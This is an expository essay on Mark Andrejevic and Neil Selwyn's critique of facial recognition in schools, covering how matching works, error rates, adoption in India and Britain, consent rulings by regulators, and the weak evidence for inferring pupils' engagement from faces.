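# Mark Andrejevic and Neil Selwyn on facial recognition and its use in schools

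## The authors, their two texts and the technology they examine

Facial recognition software extracts a face from an image and compares it with stored faces. Schools began buying it in the late 2010s, mostly to guard entrances and take the register. Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar who writes on surveillance and automation, and Neil Selwyn, a sociologist of education, are both at Monash University in Melbourne. They have argued since 2019 that the technology may have no place in schools.

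Andrejevic and Selwyn first made their case in a journal article, *Facial recognition technology in schools*. They ask whether anyone could ever justify the technology in compulsory schooling, and they lean heavily towards no. They submitted the paper to *Learning, Media and Technology* in July 2019, and the journal put it online later that year. It is usually cited as 2020, the year of the printed issue, but its examples come from 2019 or earlier. Scopus, a database of academic literature, lists 206 citations of the article.

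The book, *Facial Recognition* (Polity, 2022), covers much more ground. Its seven chapters and epilogue run from the first face-matching experiments of the 1960s to police, military, retail and humanitarian uses. Schools take up part of one chapter, on uses that promoters present as an everyday good. Andrejevic and Selwyn wrote the book as part of a project with Chris O'Neill, Gavin Smith and Xin Gu, funded by the Australian Research Council. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a chapter all five then wrote for a 2024 Cambridge handbook, covers much of the same material. Stanford University Press will publish the team's next book, *Facial Recognition in Everyday Life*, on 19 January 2027. Andrejevic, O'Malley and Selwyn wrote it with O'Neill, Gu and Smith, and it deals less with bias and accuracy than with the loss of anonymity in shared space.

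### Verification, identification and inference

Selwyn and colleagues begin by distinguishing several operations that people loosely call "facial recognition." One is verification, which compares a face with a single stored face to check whether a person is who they claim to be. Phones use it to unlock, and exam platforms use it to check through a webcam that the person taking an online test is the student who enrolled.

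Identification compares a face with many stored faces to find out who the person is. Eight public schools in Lockport, New York, used it to watch for "persons of interest", including sex offenders, people under restraining orders and former employees. Privacy International, a London campaign group, includes the case in its running list, *Facial recognition*.

Facial inference guesses a trait or state, such as gender, race or boredom, from a person's face. Some researchers on online learning treat raised brows, tightened eyelids and dimpling around the mouth as signs of how engaged a student is. Scientists dispute whether faces carry that information reliably, and accuracy figures for face matching have no bearing on the dispute. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition (identifying who is in an image) and analysis (such as estimating that person's age)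 in separate programmes.

In their 2020 article, Andrejevic and Selwyn call inference "facial detection", which can mislead because engineers use "face detection" for finding a face in a picture. The same school equipment can also be used for either verification or identification. At a lunch till, the system performs verification when a pupil taps a card and the camera confirms the owner, and identification when the pupil just looks at the camera and the software searches the whole school roll.

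### From image to match

Verification and identification share the same machinery. The software finds a face in the image and usually straightens it, with the eyes and nose as guides. It converts the face into a list of numbers, called a template. It then compares this template with a stored one and computes a similarity score, and if the score clears a threshold it declares a match. A common score is the cosine similarity of two templates *a* and *b*:

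s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score, s, is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The software declares a match if s ≥ T, where T is the threshold. For identification, it repeats the comparison for each stored template. The mathematics does not determine T. According to NIST's slides on biometrics, the owner of the system sets it "to implement a policy".

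Andrejevic and Selwyn write that the software converts a face into numbers by measuring the positions of points on it (the centre of each pupil, the bridge of the nose, the ends of an eyebrow) and the distances between them, producing a "face-print" unique to each person. This description fits older systems. Developers now train a neural network on very large sets of labelled photographs, adjusting it until it produces similar templates for two pictures of one person and dissimilar templates for pictures of different people. Nobody chooses the features, and most of the numbers correspond to nothing a person could name. The older description still appears in official announcements. According to Privacy International's *Telengana facial recognition system will include AI*, the Indian state of Telangana planned a roll-call system for 2.6 million pupils with templates "based on 72 points on the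 face".

Most of the argument still holds after the correction, because objections to reducing pupils to numbers, or to scanning children who cannot decline, apply to learned features as much as to measured distances. Andrejevic and Selwyn's worry that pupils would have to contort their faces until the software accepted them is weaker, since networks trained on varied photographs cope much better with expression and angle. Another worry is stronger, because a pupil who disputes a match cannot point to the measurement that went wrong. The word "unique" is also not quite accurate, since the software computes only a degree of resemblance.

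### What a small error rate does in a school

In a hypothetical school with illustrative figures, there are 1,000 pupils, none of them on the school's watch list of banned people. Cameras scan each pupil four times a day, which makes 4,000 searches, and 0.1% of searches produce a false match, in which the system wrongly identifies a pupil as someone on the list. Staff therefore get 4 false alerts a day, or 720 in a 180-day year. If people who really are on the list turned up ten times that year and the cameras caught them every time, 720 of the 730 alerts, nearly 99%, would still be false. The false alerts would also be spread unevenly among pupils, because a pupil who resembles someone on the list one day will resemble them the next.

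The school can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts false matches tenfold, to 72 a year. A higher threshold also rejects more true matches, because two photographs of the same person taken years apart, or in poor light, score lower than two good portraits. If the share of banned visitors the cameras miss rises from 2% to 10%, the school misses five of every 50 visits by banned people instead of one. When a roll-call system rejects a true match, it records a child who is in the classroom as absent.

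A longer watch list also makes false matches more likely. If two strangers match with probability *f* at a given threshold, the probability of at least one false match in a search against *N* stored faces is about 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when that product is small. This treats the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly true. If *f* is one in 100,000 and the list has 100 people, the result is the 0.1% above. With 1,000 people, it is about 1%, or 40 false alerts a day from the same pupils and cameras. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) accordingly treats the false positive rate as a function of the number of people enrolled and the threshold.

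NIST has used a false match rate of 0.1%, or one search in a thousand, as a test point. In results from July 2024, algorithms from the Japanese firm NEC operating at that rate missed 0.15% of the people they should have found, as ID Tech Wire reported in *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The trade site described this as correct identification 99.85% of the time, but a school running at the same false match rate would still have its 720 false alerts.

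Algorithms have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor describing its own results, says it came first in NIST's latest mugshot tests, including a search against 12 million identities, and made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than its 2025 entry. A school's list is far smaller, so a good algorithm with good pictures could do far better than the invented school, but good pictures are hard to get in a corridor. Selwyn and colleagues note that even airports, which have strong light, passport photographs and passengers who want the camera to recognise them, report success only "well in excess" of 99%. They take this to mean that the system fails to recognise one passenger in every few hundred.

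Facial recognition is also less reliable for children. NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects found more false matches among children and the elderly than among middle-aged adults. *Does face recognition accuracy vary with age?*, a support page from SAFR, which markets the technology to schools, also concludes that false matches are more common among younger people. However, the NIST chart it reproduces plots false non-matches, in which software fails to match two photographs of the same person. SAFR notes that this rate rises for children up to the age of five. The 2019 report also found that false match rates often differed between ethnic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred, though the gaps varied a great deal between algorithms. Because of that variation, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* includes a table, last updated in March 2025, of indicators for how both kinds of error change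 with age, sex and race. IDEMIA claims to be in the top tier for fairness in false positives.

Gaps of this size would matter in the invented school. If 100 of its 1,000 pupils belonged to a group with ten times the false match rate of the others, those 100 would set off just over half of the false alerts. The harm from a false alert depends on how staff respond. At Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot shoplifters, staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the case and reports at least nine wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States by March 2026.

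### The forecast of 2019 and the record since

Andrejevic and Selwyn found four uses of facial recognition in education. The most prominent was campus security, above all in the United States, where fear of shootings had pushed yearly spending on school security to $2.7 billion. Vendors offered systems to spot intruders, guns and even pupils in unusual clothes. Roll-call software was spreading in Britain and Australia, where one product, LoopLearn, was marketed as saving teachers up to 2.5 hours a week. Such software also appealed to institutions in India, where students answered the register for absent friends. Online courses used webcams to check who was sitting an exam and whether they stayed in front of the screen. The fourth use, monitoring students' engagement, was still largely experimental.

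Andrejevic and Selwyn predicted "steady adoption" of facial recognition in schools through the 2020s. They reasoned that schools already had cameras and named photographs of every pupil, and that hardly anyone was objecting.

Privacy International's *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published on 9 November 2026, confirms less than it first appears to, because several of its cases are old. It lists a planned attendance system for more than 52,000 schools in the Indian state of Karnataka, cameras at 32 entryways in a Texas school district, and reports of use in nearly 1,000 schools in China and more than 60 institutions in Russia. It also lists cameras that investigators found in Serbian procurement data, which are capable of facial recognition but may not be used for it. Privacy International dates the Texas case, in the Barbers Hill district, to October 2019, the month in which the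 journal accepted the article. The Chinese figure comes from a report of March 2020. Both cases describe the situation that Andrejevic and Selwyn were already examining.

Karnataka is new, and it has gone further than the word "planned" suggests. An order of 21 June 2025 covered 52,686 government and aided schools with over 52 lakh (5.2 million) pupils, according to Telecom Live's *E-attendance to be rolled out in government-aided schools in Karnataka*. Teachers would use a phone app that captures a class of 50 within seconds, as Belur described in *AI-based facial recognition tech for govt school attendance in Karnataka*. Within days the government disowned the idea amid a row over privacy, as Shivani (2025) reported in *Karnataka scraps facial recognition plan for govt school attendance*. The plan came back all the same. The Independent's *Classrooms to be fitted with AI face-recognition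 to track student attendance* described a severe backlash from child rights activists, and 31 organisations asked the chief minister to cancel the project. (Privacy International, summarising that article, gives the number of pupils as 525,000. That would be ten to a school, and looks like a slip in converting lakhs.)

In February 2026 Karnataka made facial recognition attendance compulsory in schools, according to Bhatkallys' *Karnataka govt makes face recognition attendance compulsory in schools* (2026). After a trial in Gadag district, the state launched the system on or shortly before 1 June, the date of Sundararajan's *Karnataka launches 'Nirantara' AI-based facial recognition attendance system for schools, PU colleges* (2026). The approved cost was about 2.16 crore (21.6 million) rupees, or about four rupees a pupil. The Urdu news site Sahil Online reported in *بنگلورو کے بلدیاتی اسکولوں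 میں چہرہ شناسی حاضری نظام* that by September a state minister had said government schools already used the system and had ordered Bengaluru's municipal schools to adopt it.

The state's stated aims include stopping fraud in the free midday meal scheme and acting against teachers who submit false figures, according to Madhyamam's *Facial Recognition for Attendance in Bengaluru* (2026), a report in Malayalam. Privacy International concludes that a child's lunch now depends on a face scan. That follows only if schools refuse food to children the app fails to match. At NEC's miss rate of 0.15%, there would be about 7,800 such children a day if every pupil were present.

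Other governments are also introducing facial recognition in schools. West Bengal's education minister promised to phase in facial recognition attendance at every government school but gave no starting date, IANS reported in *Face recognition-based biometric attendance system soon* (2026). Schools in Sindh, Pakistan, began using a system that works without an internet connection, according to Khan's *Sindh introduces facial recognition attendance system in Schools* (2026). According to Privacy International's list, 109 schools in Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, had installed 218 cameras by February 2025, 144 of them linked to the police.

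Adoption elsewhere has been uneven. Nine schools in North Ayrshire, Scotland, began using facial recognition to take lunch payments in October 2021, and within about a week at least two British schools had dropped similar plans in favour of fingerprints, as Biometric Update reported in *Facial recognition in schools*. French authorities stopped trials in Nice and Marseille, and New York State has banned the technology from its schools. Privacy International, which campaigns against these systems, collects examples and asks readers to send more, so its map cannot show how fast their use is growing. The dated cases support a narrower claim than the forecast, namely that the largest expansion has come from state governments in India that want accurate attendance registers. Andrejevic and Selwyn gave that motive one sentence in 2019.

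## The argument against facial recognition in schools

By 2019 San Francisco had banned its public agencies from using facial recognition, while schools were buying it with little argument. Andrejevic and Selwyn attribute the difference mostly to convenience. Schools already have cameras and named photographs, and because they see the same people every day, the software is easier to run there than in a hospital or a library. In the United States, fear of shootings had been driving spending on school security for years. The US market for school and college cameras, access control and alert systems was worth roughly $768 million in 2014, according to *Smart technology in the classroom* (2020), and Virginia's schools received $6 million for security upgrades after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School.

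Re-using school photographs raises a separate problem, because parents consented only to a class portrait, not to a searchable database. This point comes from Data Smart Schools' *Facial recognition and facial detection in schools*, a May 2019 blog post in which much of the article's argument first appeared.

Andrejevic and Selwyn raise seven objections to facial recognition in schools. They argue that it reduces pupils to measurements, makes race and gender more prominent in schools' decisions, leaves pupils no way to avoid it, removes their chance to go unnoticed, makes schools more authoritarian, leads schools to automate one decision after another, and does most harm to pupils who do not fit standard categories. Much of this adapts two essays about society at large, one by Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who called facial recognition the perfect tool for oppression, and one by Luke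 Stark, who compared it to plutonium. Andrejevic and Selwyn did no fieldwork for the article, and nearly everything they say about the effect on pupils is prediction. By 2019 they could point to products on sale, a few trials and one fine.

### Pupils as measurements

Andrejevic and Selwyn think facial recognition is dehumanising in itself. A face is one of the most personal things about anyone, and a person looking at it can see misery or a glimmer of recognition, but the software extracts only numbers, usually from images that no human ever looks at. Andrejevic and Selwyn also expect pupils to start adapting to the software. Pupils might contort their faces to be recognised, though newer software makes this less likely, and cynical pupils might learn to dimple their mouths so that the software classes them as learning.

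Andrejevic and Selwyn offer no observations of pupils gaming these systems, but some came later from China. ARTICLE 19, a human rights organisation, found in 2021 that pupils feigned interest to win rewards from a classroom monitoring system made by Hanwang Education, according to the Digital Futures Commission's *Automated empathy in education*. The prediction about gaming therefore came true for a system that guesses at attention, but pupils have no reason to feign interest when facial recognition is used to pay for lunch.

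Schools have always turned pupils into numbers, and a tick in a register records even less about a child than a facial recognition template does. Turning pupils into numbers is a problem when it replaces somebody's attention to them. It did not in the North Ayrshire school canteens, where a member of the catering staff took each photograph and chose between the candidates if the software offered several, as it might with identical siblings. (These details come from *North Ayrshire Council’s use of Facial Recognition Technology in its schools*, a letter from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.) Automated roll-call is more worrying, because calling the register is one of the few moments when a teacher looks at every pupil in turn.

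### The value of going unnoticed

Obscurity is the practical ability to go unnoticed or unidentified among others. It is weaker than secrecy. A girl who eats lunch alone behind the gym is in plain view, but nobody writes it down. If cameras identify everyone by default, someone can search the log and see where she has eaten every day since September.

Andrejevic and Selwyn argue that some pupils need obscurity, because staying at the back can be a legitimate way to cope with school and to control how others interpret their behaviour. They cite a chapter from 2000, "Who are the Wallflowers?", which is older than the technology. The chapter can support the claim that some pupils value being inconspicuous, but Andrejevic and Selwyn offer only reasoning for the claim that cameras would take this away from them.

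However, teachers have a duty to know where children are, and a child who fades into the background may be the one they should notice. In a village school of 60 pupils, nobody is obscure anyway. These are good answers to complaints about an electronic register, which need record no more than the paper one did, but poor ones where cameras follow pupils around the building, because looking after children does not require a permanent record of who stood next to whom. In 2019 SAFR was marketing this more intrusive use, telling schools that knowing where students and staff were would help them analyse threats.

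### Discipline and the standard pupil

Schools exist partly to control children. Andrejevic and Selwyn expect facial recognition to strengthen that side of school life, because schools buy it to control who enters the building and where they go next. Staff who could find anyone at any moment would think of other uses for that power, and pupils would behave more cautiously and more alike.

Andrejevic and Selwyn support this objection with a set of quotations from Hartzog and Selinger, including the claim that surveillance with facial recognition is "intrinsically oppressive". That claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the objection, because if the oppression is intrinsic, it makes no difference that schools are disciplinary places. Andrejevic and Selwyn mostly argue that the oppression depends on the school, since they say the technology will worsen authoritarian tendencies that a school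 already has. In that case, rules about use could limit it.

*Reimagining Attendance*, a later study of attitudes, surveyed 112 teaching staff at a private Saudi medical college, not a school, and included focus groups with 26 staff. Although 85.7% of those surveyed rated attendance by facial recognition easy to use, 51.8% showed good acceptance of it. Lecturers' opinions of the technology cannot show whether it makes a school harsher. Comparing punishments before and after a school installed face-matching cameras would test this much better.

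Andrejevic and Selwyn object that the categories in school databases would put marginalised pupils at a disadvantage. They follow Os Keyes, who defines "queer" partly as freedom from fixed definitions and argues that data science threatens queer people because it depends on norms and discrete categories. Decisions would be worse for pupils whose data is incomplete or contradictory. Staff might miss a real problem or act on an unwarranted assumption. Andrejevic and Selwyn expect facial recognition to reinforce hierarchies of race and class in a similar way.

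But face matching needs no such categories, because the software compares two templates and neither has to contain a gender. Problems are more likely to come from the record attached to the template. The Department for Education's *Protection of biometric data of children in schools and colleges* (2026), the current guidance for England, notes that these systems often contain names and pupil characteristics too. A trans pupil might see an old name come up on the till, though a swipe card linked to the same record would cause the same problem.

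Developers usually answer complaints about unequal treatment by promising more diverse training photographs. Andrejevic and Selwyn reply, again following Keyes, that software which recognises black pupils more accurately can do them more harm. Whether it does depends on what happens after the match. At a lunch till, better accuracy helps, because a pupil whom the software fails to recognise is left waiting. In a school that disciplines black pupils unfairly, accurate tracking could make things worse, though fewer false matches would still spare some innocent children.

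### Opting out of a camera

A pupil can leave her phone at home or stay off social media, but most schools have dress codes that forbid her to cover her face. Andrejevic and Selwyn conclude that she cannot refuse facial recognition, even if the school has an opt-out procedure, because the system has to scan her face to identify her as someone who has opted out.

Suppose a pupil who has refused facial recognition walks past a corridor camera. The software checks her face against the stored ones. If the school has kept her template with a note not to track her, it holds biometric data on pupils who refused. If it stores only enrolled pupils' templates, the template made from her scan should match nothing, and the software can delete it. Even then, the camera has scanned her. The Department for Education says live facial recognition, the kind that works like CCTV, captures the biometric data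 of everyone in range, and it counts any operation on such data as processing.

If the system stores only enrolled faces, it cannot distinguish a pupil who has opted out from an intruder at an entrance, so staff must either stop her or get used to ignoring alerts. It may also match her to another pupil. In the hypothetical school, a search against 1,000 stored faces has about a 1% chance of a false match, so over 720 scans a year the system would log her under another pupil's name about seven times.

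The makers of LoopLearn, the Australian roll-call product, answered privacy concerns by explaining where the data went. Gizmodo Australia reported that a sensor on the classroom wall took a single image and that the data stayed temporarily on the school's own server. A pupil who had opted out would still be in the image unless someone moved her out of the frame.

The argument that pupils cannot opt out applies to cameras that sweep a room or corridor, but not to ones that pupils approach one at a time. In North Ayrshire, the operator of the lunch till took one still photograph of the pupil at the front of the queue, so a pupil paying another way could have avoided the camera. Andrejevic and Selwyn partly allow for this, since they aim the argument at "non-cooperative" systems. England's non-statutory guidance now makes a similar distinction. It calls live facial recognition "not appropriate"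 in schools, but leaves other kinds to schools that can show they are necessary and proportionate, while warning that they often will not be for lunch payments.

### Consent when attendance is compulsory

Even pupils who can avoid the camera may not feel free to. The Swedish case is a good test of this because the trial was fairly careful. A high school in Skellefteå used facial recognition to register 22 students for three weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Swedish data protection authority issues first fine for biometrics use under GDPR*. Guardians gave explicit consent, students could opt out, and the data was kept on an offline computer in a locked cabinet, according to *How to interpret Sweden's first GDPR fine on facial recognition in school*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Forrester's *A Lesson On Facial Recognition, Privacy, And GDPR From The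 Far North* reports that some people did refuse.

The Swedish regulator, now known as IMY, fined the municipality 200,000 kronor (about €20,000) anyway. IMY's *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019) explains that consent was not a valid legal basis because of the "clear imbalance" between the students and the authority. IMY also found that the school had not assessed the risks adequately or consulted the regulator first. The fine came in August 2019, after Andrejevic and Selwyn submitted their article but before the journal accepted it. They cite the fine as a rare instance of resistance.

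The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has treated the imbalance as something a school can overcome. North Ayrshire Council began capturing templates on 6 September 2021 for a system affecting 2,569 pupils. It claimed that 97% of parents had consented, according to Privacy International's *ICO warns North Ayrshire Council for adopting facial recognition in schools*. But the council had written in its consent form that a new method "is being introduced", and in an email that it would use facial recognition for all secondary pupils who wanted school meals. Its FAQ mentioned an alternative but did not explain how it would work. The ICO concluded that consent was unlikely to have been freely given.

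The council had also asked parents to decide for pupils in the first three years of secondary school, although Scots law presumes that children of 12 and over can consent for themselves. It did not consult parents or pupils beforehand because, it said, the scheme would be "entirely consent based". It planned to keep data for five years after a pupil left or until the pupil's 23rd birthday, whichever was later. When the ICO asked why, the council admitted it had no justification.

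The ICO told the council that lawful use of the technology in schools might be possible, and its statement *Using FRT in schools* (31 January 2023) mentions possible benefits. Privacy International reports that critics were disappointed that the regulator had not questioned the technology itself. The ICO's later *Case study* is stricter. It says a school must offer a genuine alternative, such as a swipe card or cash, and pupils who choose it must not wait longer or pay more. It adds that facial recognition is unlikely to be necessary for providing school lunches. A school is therefore also unlikely to be able to rely on public task as its legal basis, because it would have to show necessity.

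Chelmer Valley High School in Essex, which has about 1,200 students, switched its canteen from fingerprints to facial recognition in March 2023, less than two months after the ICO's statement. According to the ICO's *Reprimand* (2024), the school assumed that every pupil consented unless a parent opted out. This was not valid because consent requires an affirmative act, and most of the students were competent to decide for themselves. The formal breach was the school's failure to assess the risks before starting. The school completed an assessment in November 2023 and obtained opt-in consent from students, which the ICO welcomed.

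The two regulators differ over whether a good alternative can make up for an unequal relationship. Privacy International's *Consent in Schools*, published on 2 December 2026, gives reasons to doubt that it can. Education is a human right and usually compulsory. Parents who object can rarely change schools, because of distance, fees or a child's disability, and keeping a child at home may lead to prosecution. Leaving the school is therefore no real alternative, but a swipe card might still be one. Even then, pupils or their parents may still agree to facial recognition to please the people who mark the pupils' work. The refusals in Skellefteå show that some families could say no, but not how many others wanted to.

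### Safety, saved time and public approval

Several of the security claims made for "smart cameras" are about detecting weapons or movements rather than matching faces. Andrejevic and Selwyn describe ZeroEyes, which claims its cameras can spot an armed attacker and alert officials, and Athena, which claims to recognise violent behaviour. Face matching can help keep a banned adult out, but it catches only people whose photographs are already on the list, and a pupil who brings a gun to school is normally allowed in the building. Andrejevic and Selwyn quote a critic, Andrew Ferguson, who calls the systems "security theatre". Neither Ferguson nor the vendors quoted give any measure of attacks prevented, which would be hard to produce because shootings are rare at any single school.

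Regulators accept some surveillance on safety grounds. According to the EDPB's *Camera surveillance during daytime is justified at Swedish school to prevent fires* (2023), IMY found daytime cameras justified at a Stockholm school for fire prevention, though the case still ended in a fine and a compliance order. A school facing a specific danger may therefore need only cameras that do not identify people automatically.

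The claims about time are specific, but they are estimates by people who wanted to use or sell the systems. The Skellefteå board said that taking the register took 10 minutes per class and that automating it would save 17,280 hours a year. That is 103,680 registers, or 576 on each day of a 180-day year, and it assumes that the software takes no time and that nobody has to correct it. LoopLearn's promise of up to 2.5 hours a week comes to six minutes a lesson for a teacher with 25 lessons. The Swedish pilot produced one practical finding in favour of facial recognition, which gives students nothing to carry. Forrester reports that the supplier, Tieto, also tried radio tags, but so many students forgot them that the attendance data was incomplete and inaccurate.

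The public was also more favourable than the article's argument might suggest. *Digital Lessons?* (Selwyn, 2019) reports a November 2018 survey of 2,052 Australian adults, of whom 45.9% approved of facial recognition in schools, 24.2% disapproved and 29.9% were not sure. It was the most popular of nine emerging technologies, just ahead of online exams (44.1%) and far ahead of automated essay grading (22.7%). Andrejevic and Selwyn later cited the survey as showing "high levels of approval", which is fair relative to the other eight technologies, although less than a majority approved.

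The survey's wording probably increased approval, because it described the technology as video tracking "to monitor attendance and ensure student safety" and didn't mention stored face data, errors or a right to refuse. Approval was 55.8% among people aged 60 and over and 40.0% among those aged 18 to 29, who had been at school most recently. Nobody of school age took part. Selwyn recommended sustained public debate and warned that the desire for safety should not hide less desirable consequences. According to ADM+S's *Australians like facial recognition for ID*, 90% of respondents to a later Australian survey on facial recognition generally wanted to know when and where someone was using it on them, and respondents also wanted the chance to consent.

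Andrejevic and Selwyn think there is a strong case for rejecting facial recognition altogether, but they doubt that pupils will get the chance, because most can't refuse a school's cameras, just as they can't refuse its timetable. They therefore expect resistance to be sporadic and playful, made up of what the French theorist Michel de Certeau called "tactics", the improvisations of people who cannot change the rules. Their examples include masks, asymmetrical haircuts and face adornments that confuse the software, though most of these would break the dress codes they describe a few pages earlier. English law lets pupils refuse more directly. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012, a pupil's refusal overrides a parent's consent, and the school must provide another way to get lunch, but for the first eight months at Chelmer Valley, pupils could opt out only through a parent.

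## Inferring emotion, gender and race from faces

English law gives a right to refuse systems that recognise people. That right may not cover software that estimates whether a pupil is bored, because such software need not recognise anyone. Researchers have continued to develop this software since 2019, and the European Union has banned it in schools.

### From video to a label

Many of these systems use the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides expressions into numbered "action units", which are muscle movements such as raising the brow or tightening the lips. Software finds the face in each frame and estimates how likely each unit is. Newer systems often skip the action units and pass the cropped face straight to a neural network. One such system, described in *PriorNet* (Vedernikov, 2026), takes 16 frames from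 each clip and inserts a blank image where it finds no face, because a missing face may mean that the person has turned away.

The software then needs examples that people have labelled. Trained observers may sit in the classroom and note who looks bored, strangers may rate short webcam clips, or pupils may fill in a questionnaire. Training adjusts a program called a classifier until its output matches these labels as closely as possible, and researchers test it on pupils whose data was not used in training. The classifier can then score any new video, and a teacher might see the score as a number or a colour.

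In *SetEasy*, Xie, Yang and Liu (2026) tested a system that went from collecting data on students to suggesting where they should sit. They collected 331 sets of class data from 23 students over four weeks at a secondary school in southern China. A camera at the front checked once a second for raised hands, writing, dozing and phone use, and wristbands recorded the students' pulse and skin response. After each class the students answered five questions, including whether they had only pretended to take part. The researchers trained a model to predict these answers from 62 measurements, and the teacher received a heat map of the room with a suggested seating plan.

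The model's typical error fell from 0.75 to 0.53, with answers scored from 1 to 5. The benefit to the class is less clear because Xie and colleagues report it in two ways. They first say that engagement rose from 0.30 to 0.70, and elsewhere that it rose by about 45% after seven weekly cycles, even though the study lasted four weeks. The system also used data from wristbands and behaviour, so its results don't measure how much can be inferred from faces alone.

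### What the accuracy figures measure

Andrejevic and Selwyn cite two reviews for the claim that faces show how learning is going. They quote Dewan and colleagues (2019), who described the face as a "continuous and non-intrusive way" into a learner's state of mind, and they cite Sidney D'Mello for the idea that expressions can point to gaps in knowledge, boredom or anxiety. D'Mello was more cautious than that suggests. In *Emotional Learning Analytics* (2017), he concluded that "we know little about emotions, and even less on emotions during learning", and he described affective states as impossible to measure directly.

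The 2022 edition of the chapter, *Emotional Learning Analytics* by D’Mello and Jensen, describes a test in real lessons. Bosch and colleagues filmed 137 middle and high school students playing a physics game in small groups. Observers noted who looked bored, confused, frustrated, delighted or absorbed, and software tried to reproduce their notes from the students' faces and movements. It scored between 0.610 and 0.867 on a measure called AUROC:

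AUROC = P(score of a bored moment > score of a moment that is not bored)

On the AUROC scale, a coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. If three pupils in a class of 30 looked bored, and the software flagged two of them and nine of the other 27, its AUROC would be about 0.67. That is within the range Bosch and colleagues found, yet nine of the 11 flagged pupils would not look bored. The software they tested also needed a visible face, which it had in only 65% of cases. Adding data on what students did in the game let it cover 98% of cases.

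Other researchers have compared facial expressions with what people say they feel. In *Facial expression recognition reveals students’ engagement in online class*, Hu and Gao (2025) captured the faces of adults learning Chinese online every ten seconds and used Microsoft software to score them for happiness. Across 54 learners, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with positive emotional engagement (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). They had no significant correlation with the effort learners said they made, their learning strategies or their absorption in the lesson. Of 16 items on a mood questionnaire, only "happy" (0.33) and "loving" (0.32) correlated significantly with the scores. Hu and Gao tested many relationships, so the few significant results, with p-values between 0.015 and 0.022, should be treated with some caution.

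The match was much worse over two-minute stretches, where the correlation between detected happiness and reported pleasure was 0.07. Learners rated their pleasure at 0.78 out of 1 on average, while the software scored their happiness at 0.03. The software also detected more happiness when learners were asking or answering questions than when they were listening, so a teacher who trusted the score would underrate attentive listeners. The learners were also fairly willing subjects, since Hu and Gao had excluded 42 of their 102 recruits for not using their cameras enough.

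General-purpose AI models have done poorly with individual students, although the published test covers models that are old by the standards of late 2026. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, gave five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, one frame from each of 300 webcam clips and asked for one of four levels of engagement. The best result was 39.0% correct, when always choosing the commonest level would have scored 35.3%. Models that researchers had trained for the task reached 55–65% in earlier work. Goyal and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky agreement:

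κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Their version penalises large errors more than small ones. Kappa was about 0.10 at best for individual students but about 0.60 for pictures of whole classrooms. However, the classroom labels came from a formula that scored a bowed head or a phone as 0, reading or writing as 2 and a raised hand as 3, so a model can do well on that test by detecting raised hands.

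### Whether the label matches the feeling

Software that copied its observers perfectly would also copy their mistakes. If it picks up nothing about a pupil's feelings beyond what the labels contain, the correlations multiply:

r(software, feeling) = r(software, label) × r(label, feeling)

Suppose the software's ratings correlate at 0.8 with observers' ratings, and the observers' ratings correlate at 0.4 with what pupils feel. The software's correlation with the feelings would then be only 0.32, so a paper that reports only the 0.8 makes the software look much better than it is. Developers know that the labels are weak, and Vedernikov calls them coarse, subjective and dependent on the protocol used to collect them. Questionnaires measure feelings more directly, but some pupils cannot put their feelings into words and others do not want to.

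The psychological case against reading emotions from faces was already strong when the article appeared. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they also found that people often feel an emotion without making the expected face (limited reliability), that the same face can go with different emotions or none (lack of specificity), and that researchers have not accounted well enough for culture and context (limited generalisability).

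In *Heart rates, facial expressions and self-reports*, a later classroom study, Guedat-Bittighoffer, Moufidi and colleagues (2025) start from this criticism and accept that a smile need not mean happiness. They followed three adults learning French in Angers over 16 sessions, looked for departures from each person's baseline, and checked them against classroom observations and questionnaires. Using a personal baseline should help avoid misreading someone whose resting face looks cross, but three people are too few to show how well it works.

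Even when software reads a student's emotion correctly, the teacher may learn little about the lesson from it. Yamamoto Ravenor (2023), in *AI-Based Facial Emotion Recognition Solutions for Education*, imagines one student who is happily in love and cannot concentrate, and another whose parents are bankrupt and who badly wants to learn about banking. An experienced teacher may sense that the cause lies outside the classroom. Yamamoto Ravenor argues that no one knows how to give software that ability, and doubts that correcting a student's general mood is a teacher's job.

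### Physiognomy and control over disclosure

Girginova (2024), in *Mark Andrejevic and Neil Selwyn, Facial Recognition*, says that Andrejevic and Selwyn's book treats inference as a return to physiognomy, the largely discredited practice of reading character from faces. Zucchetti Filho (2023), in *Mark Andrejevic and Neil Selwyn (2022) Facial Recognition*, also links their criticism (p. 133) to phrenology, which judged character from the shape of the skull. The comparison fits software that claims to spot a criminal or a good employee, but it fits software that looks for boredom less well, because physiognomists read permanent traits from fixed features, while engagement software reads a passing state from movement.

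In practice the software can confuse who a person is with how engaged they are. Goyal and colleagues found that one of their models, CLIP, grouped pictures by who was in them, with all four levels of engagement mixed together in each group. A classifier built on such features could easily learn to treat a certain kind of face as bored. Expressions can also be ambiguous, since a furrowed brow may be a sign of concentration or confusion, or just a habit.

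Selwyn and colleagues argue that automation gives hunches a "patina of (false) scientific accuracy". Goyal and colleagues' benchmark supports this too. They showed GPT-4o the same pictures three times, and it gave the same answer every time for only 68% of them. A teacher who saw one score on a dashboard couldn't tell that a second run might change it.

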